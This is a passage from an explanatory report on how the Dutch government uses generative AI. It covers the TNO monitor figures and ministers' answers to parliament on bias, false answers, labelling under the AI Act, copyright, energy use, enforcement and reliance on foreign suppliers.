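| Origin of the underlying model | 44 American, 3 Dutch or other European, 34 unknown |
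| Risk category | 3 high-risk, 8 "impactful", 28 other, 42 unknown |
| Impact assessment | 33 done, 1 under way, 1 not done, 46 unknown |

Digital Government's *Government-wide Monitor on Generative AI* (2025), the government's own announcement, gave as its first key finding that the number of applications had grown from 8 to 81 in a year. Use almost certainly grew, but probably less than tenfold. The 8 came from a scan of all kinds of AI, in which TNO found 266 applications, according to TNO Vector's *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI*. The trade publication Computable reported that the researchers already suspected the real number was higher. The 2025 search looked specifically for generative AI, and the researchers found government bodies much more willing to talk about their use, so it would have found more applications even if use had stayed the same.

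The figure of 37 applications in regular use also calls for some caution. TNO describes Gem as implemented, although its case study shows that the chatbot was still giving scripted answers. The researchers found no application that an organisation had stopped, but this probably reflects what organisations publish more than their success rate. They did not test the tools' quality and could not establish whether the 81 applications are representative.

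The organisations assign the risk categories themselves and do not always agree. The municipality of Zeist and the media regulator classed their use of Copilot as high-risk, while the province of Groningen and three regional safety authorities put theirs in the lowest category. Some of these differences may be justified, because the risk depends on what people use Copilot for. But the Netherlands Court of Audit had already concluded in 2024 that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

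TNO stopped collecting data less than two months after Szabó published the 2025 position, so these numbers are too early to show its effect. The government preferred European technology, but the model was American in 44 of the 47 cases where TNO could identify its origin. TNO plans to repeat the monitor every year, but a 2026 edition does not seem to be out yet.

The largest gap is individual use, which TNO left out. Szabó's successor could not say how many civil servants used chatbots under consumer terms, and wrote that this was hard to find out. One of TNO's interviewees had seen an enormous amount of such use. The interviewee's organisation offered staff a safer chatbot instead of simply blocking the tools, because it expected that staff would get around a block and that it would then no longer know what they were doing. Many other organisations have done the same. Of the 81 applications,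 24 are general-purpose assistants for staff, such as the defence ministry's DefGPT and Amsterdam's ChatAmsterdam.

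## What parliament was told about public values, risks and enforcement

From November 2024, members of the digital affairs committee asked who checks the government's use of AI and what happens when an organisation breaks the rules. By the end of August 2025, they had received a long list of safeguards, most of which each organisation has to apply to itself.

### Szabó before the committee

At a budget meeting on 11 November 2024, Kathmann, of the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, told Szabó that nobody was supervising the responsible use of AI in government. She cited the low share of systems listed in the Algorithm Register and called for independent central supervision and a single risk classification for the whole government. According to the Tweede Kamer report of the meeting, she also asked whether guides, working groups and webinars were enough to get unlawful systems switched off in time,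 and what power Szabó had to require this. She proposed an extra €10 million a year for the data protection authority, which she said was getting half of what it needed.

Koekkoek, of the pro-European party Volt, said companies were scraping huge amounts of material from the internet without permission to train generative AI, and that copyright holders seemed to have little legal recourse. She wanted Szabó to consider changing the law. She also asked whether he would continue his predecessor's efforts to build public values such as privacy, democracy and non-discrimination into digital policy.

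Szabó faced 197 questions and promised written answers to those he could not get to. In his opening remarks he called responsible use of technology essential, but he also acknowledged the limits of his job. He was responsible for digitalisation within central government in general terms and coordinated with local authorities. He had not thought of AI in hospitals, for example, as his responsibility. His main promise was the Digitalisation strategy, which would be at most ten pages long and include AI among its five to seven priorities. He expected to finish it around the end of March 2025, but by the next meeting the expected date was June.

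That meeting took place on 23 April 2025, the day after Szabó published the 2025 position. The agenda still listed the provisional position of 2023, and only Koekkoek asked about the new guide. Szabó told the committee that AI had reached a tipping point. He said his predecessor had done good work on the risks, which a government has to describe first, and that it was now time to seize the opportunities. He said he would keep the risks in mind.

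The economics minister had written that the government could use AI to analyse its large stores of citizens' data and offer people tailored solutions. Valize, of the PVV, wanted Szabó to confirm that this did not involve personal data. According to the Tweede Kamer report, Szabó answered that the GDPR applies in full to training AI and that public data are the starting point, but that the use of personal data is not excluded and is subject to strict conditions. Valize then thanked him for endorsing his reading, although Szabó had not fully endorsed it.

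Koekkoek asked why the guide did not make the Algorithm Register compulsory. Szabó said that ministries had agreed to register their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, and that he would consider a legal duty if they fell behind. She asked when he would conclude that they had fallen behind. He gave no threshold, but said he would return to the question of a legal duty around the summer.

The most important exchange for enforcement was about Article 44 of the constitution, which makes each minister responsible for his or her own ministry. Six Dijkstra, of the centrist party NSC, complained that ministers hid behind it. Whenever parliament asked for something government-wide, Szabó had to reply that the other ministries decided for themselves. He agreed to seek advice on how much central direction the article allows and to report back after the summer, but he had left office by then. None of the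 six promises the chair read out at the end of the meeting was specifically about generative AI.

### Who answered the 86 questions

On 10 June 2025 the committee submitted 86 written questions about the position and the guide. Officials had drafted answers by 26 June, after consulting three other ministries and the association of municipalities, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen commissie DiZa n.a.v. overheidsbrede standpunt generatieve AI* (2025). They wrote that they had only just missed the three-week deadline, but parliament did not get the answers until 29 August.

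The cabinet had broken up in June, and the published answers give the title of State Secretary but no name. Van Marum already held the office by then, so the answers are almost certainly his. They defend a policy he inherited from Szabó.

### Bias and false answers

Van Marum assured MPs that the position covers bias, because organisations must analyse a tool's risks, which includes looking for bias. Asked about Amsterdam's Slimme Check, an algorithm for selecting welfare applications for closer investigation, he replied that it was not generative AI and so fell outside the position, but that generative AI carries similar risks. He said that in the position the government urges organisations to test data and results for prejudice and to arrange human oversight.

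This safeguard depends on the quality of the analysis, for which the position sets no minimum standard. Buyers of a commercial model usually cannot inspect its training data. They can test the results, for instance by giving the tool the same job application under a Dutch and a Moroccan name, but the position does not require any testing.

On false answers, Van Marum was open about the problem. He explained that the models are not optimised for accuracy and can present something untrue as fact, even in an organisation that has its procedures in order. He recommended three measures:

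- Train the system on data that are current, reliable and specific to the task.
- Build or buy systems that cite their sources, so that the user can check an answer.
- Involve a person in each decision who has the authority and the skill to change it.

The first measure is largely out of reach for a municipality that buys a finished product. Source references are more practical, as the nitrogen assistant in Noord-Brabant showed, but they help only if staff look them up, which takes some of the time the tool was supposed to save. The third measure has a similar weakness, because an official who has seen a hundred correct summaries may not read the next one closely.

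Van Marum pointed to existing law as the recourse for citizens affected by a mistake and announced no new complaints procedure. Citizens can object to a decision, authorities must give sound reasons for it, and both administrative law and the GDPR let people see the data used. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision with serious consequences is based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used to grant essential benefits.

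These protections work best for people who know that AI was involved. If an official rejects an application after reading a faulty AI summary of the file, the applicant can object and may well win, but might never find out where the mistake came from. The summarising tool also might not count as high-risk, and then the AI Act's right to an explanation would not apply.

### Human review and labelling

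MPs asked for a guarantee that people would always write government communications and policy documents, and asked whether people would always remain responsible for decisions. Van Marum gave no guarantee about the writing. He thought it important that staff check generative AI output before using it, and wrote that responsibility cannot lie with a tool. As far as he knew, no government body let generative AI make decisions, although it could support the assessment of permit or subsidy applications. He could not rule out that generative AI had already helped to produce government communications, and the Ministry of General Affairs was taking stock of this.

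Van Marum's answer on labelling was partly wrong. He wrote that the guide and Article 50(4) of the AI Act require AI-generated content to be recognisable, and that human review and editorial control are therefore compulsory before publication. For text, however, Article 50(4) makes review part of an exemption from labelling, not a requirement. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

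If a ministry uses a chatbot to write a web page about a new subsidy, it can publish the page without a label as long as a press officer checks it and the ministry takes editorial responsibility. If nobody checks the page, the ministry can publish it with a label. Van Marum's version would require both the check and the label. That would arguably be better for citizens, but the Act does not require it and the guide is not binding.

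Other parts of Article 50 are stricter. Chatbots must make clear that they are AI, the makers of generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable way, and users of such systems must disclose deepfakes. The labelling rule for text probably does not cover a letter to one resident, because the letter is not published. Van Marum promised to look into ways of telling citizens that AI had helped to write a text, but only if the pilots showed that the government could use generative AI responsibly in direct contact with citizens.

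Some of Szabó's answers to the Tweede Kamer suggest that all AI-generated content had to be identifiable from 2 August 2025, while others give August 2026 as the start of the transparency duties. The earlier date applies to the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date for the transparency duties in Article 50.

### Copyright and energy

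Koekkoek's concern about creators came up again in the written questions, one of which was whether the government would insist that the makers of its AI models had fairly compensated the people whose work they used. Van Marum said it would not. He treated training as a form of text and data mining, which EU copyright law allows without payment if the developer obtained the works from a legal source and the copyright holder has not reserved the right to refuse. If the holder has reserved that right, the developer needs permission, and the holder can ask for money.

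He relied for enforcement on the AI Act, which requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training material. He advised buyers to get a copyright declaration from suppliers, which may help in a later dispute, but buyers can hardly verify it. A novelist may also be unable to tell from a summary of billions of pages whether her book is among them. Van Marum called for caution with models trained on illegal copies or reserved works but did not tell organisations to refuse them.

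Van Marum chose not to set a standard for the carbon emissions of AI models, because he wanted to encourage innovation and leave organisations room to experiment. He referred to research on energy, water and emissions that the ministry had commissioned from Utrecht University, and to central government's existing policy on data centres. That policy requires the data centres to use sustainable energy and to deliver at least 50% of their electricity, averaged over a year, to the computing equipment.

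This standard is undemanding, since a data centre could meet it while using as much electricity for cooling and other overheads as for the computers. It also measures the efficiency of the building, so a ministry that uses a very large model to shorten emails can meet it as easily as one that uses a small model. In its 2024 vision, the government said it would not use generative AI that does great damage to people and the planet. Without a limit, or even a duty to measure, it is hard to see how an organisation could tell when it had broken that promise.

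### Who enforces the rules

One MP asked what would happen if an organisation bought an AI application without a risk analysis, and whether the government would take it out of use. Van Marum referred to his general answer on supervision, in which he described several regulators but did not answer the question.

The data protection authority oversees compliance with the GDPR and coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights monitors equal treatment, and market surveillance authorities would enforce much of the AI Act. The cabinet was still arranging that supervision and promised parliament more information in autumn 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models and can take a model off the market in some cases.

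All these bodies enforce laws, whereas the position is government policy. In many cases this makes no difference. For example, a ministry that enters medical files into an unsuitable chatbot is probably breaking the GDPR, and the data protection authority can order it to stop. But a municipality that buys a chatbot for brainstorming, uses no personal data and skips the risk analysis has violated the position but probably no law. A regulator would have no obvious reason to intervene, and Van Marum did not identify anyone else who would. He wrote that every level of government had committed itself to the guide and that each organisation now had to spread it internally.

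The ban on tools under consumer terms depends on the same self-discipline. Van Marum expected civil servants to be less likely to use free tools if their employer gave them a safe one. Organisations could also ask their IT suppliers to block websites, but that was their own responsibility. When MPs asked what would happen to someone who used a consumer tool anyway, he referred them to these measures and mentioned no sanction.

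He also hoped to raise awareness through training. The AI Act had required organisations since February 2025 to make sure their staff understood the AI they used, and the interior ministry was preparing tests and model instructions. MPs asked whether he would require civil servants to take a course before using AI. He again left training to the organisations.

Kathmann and Koekkoek had argued that firmer rules were needed because voluntary ones had already failed. Central government had left most of its AI systems out of the Algorithm Register, and parliament could not check systems it did not know about. The data protection authority had made a similar point in 2023, when it asked for a rule binding on ministries. The government replied that organisations needed flexibility, that safe alternatives would draw people away from risky tools, and that regulators already enforced the law.

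The government has a reasonable case on individual use, because staff can get around a block, as one of TNO's interviewees noted. But the safe alternative has to be available. Managers at the health ministry knew that staff were using free ChatGPT for parliamentary answers, so a lack of awareness among junior staff cannot be the whole explanation. A busy department can easily ignore a ban if there is no known sanction and nobody measures compliance.

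The case for voluntary rules is weaker for risk analyses and registration, because these are tasks for organisations, which can keep records and show them to an inspector. Van Marum confirmed that government bodies had agreed to register high-risk systems and those with a considerable impact on people, but registration of other generative AI remained optional. He recommended registering these too because it makes democratic control easier. A legal duty to register would have given parliament the overview it kept asking for without stopping anyone from experimenting.

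### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Central government's app policy firmly bans one category of AI apps, those from countries with an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands. Civil servants therefore cannot open the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on central government work devices. The ban predates the answers and is separate from the 2025 position. It shows that central government can enforce a rule on AI tools by technical means when it considers the threat serious enough.

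DeepSeek also releases models that anyone can download. An organisation could run one on its own servers without sending data to China, and Van Marum did not say whether the ban covers this.

American products were the bigger practical issue, since nearly all the models TNO could trace were American. MPs asked why the position only recommended European AI rather than requiring it. Van Marum agreed that dependence was a problem and added that European suppliers often meet European safety standards sooner. But he thought requiring them was unworkable because the Netherlands and the EU were still behind in developing AI applications.

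He gave a similar reason for not requiring open source: a closed system may sometimes meet security or functional requirements better. The government's principle was therefore "open source, unless".

Szabó had made much the same argument in April, when he urged people to buy Dutch but admitted that European products were only sometimes as good as those from elsewhere. He hoped that Europe could catch up in five to ten years, partly with the help of AI. He also told Van der Werf, of the liberal party D66, that procurement law and trade agreements limit the sovereignty requirements the government can set in its tenders. A European-only rule would therefore have run into legal trouble.

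Parliament wanted to go further, and in the spring of 2025 it adopted a motion by Six Dijkstra asking the cabinet to investigate how AI models could, in principle, run locally on government systems. It also asked the cabinet to explore with local authorities how this could become the norm. In August there was still no concrete plan, and Van Marum promised a progress report that autumn.

Local use would keep prompts and documents on the government's own machines, and a foreign company could not simply switch off the service. But organisations can run a model themselves only if they can obtain a copy, which generally means an open model. Microsoft 365 Copilot and Zuid-Holland's PZH-Assist depend on models in Microsoft's cloud, so a strict rule requiring local use would force their users to switch tools. Local use would also require powerful computers and people to maintain them, which a small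 municipality could hardly afford alone.

When MPs asked how he would prevent government bodies from turning to American and Chinese AI en masse, Van Marum mentioned a Dutch alternative, the state-funded language model GPT-NL. He hoped that government use of Dutch models would encourage their makers to improve them. This is a sensible aim, but municipalities would have to accept a possibly weaker product now for the sake of a better one later, and a recommendation gives them little reason to do so.

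Van Marum came closest to making a commitment when he wrote that, when the government bought or used AI, it would give priority as far as possible to applications based on models developed and tested at the planned AI factory in Groningen.
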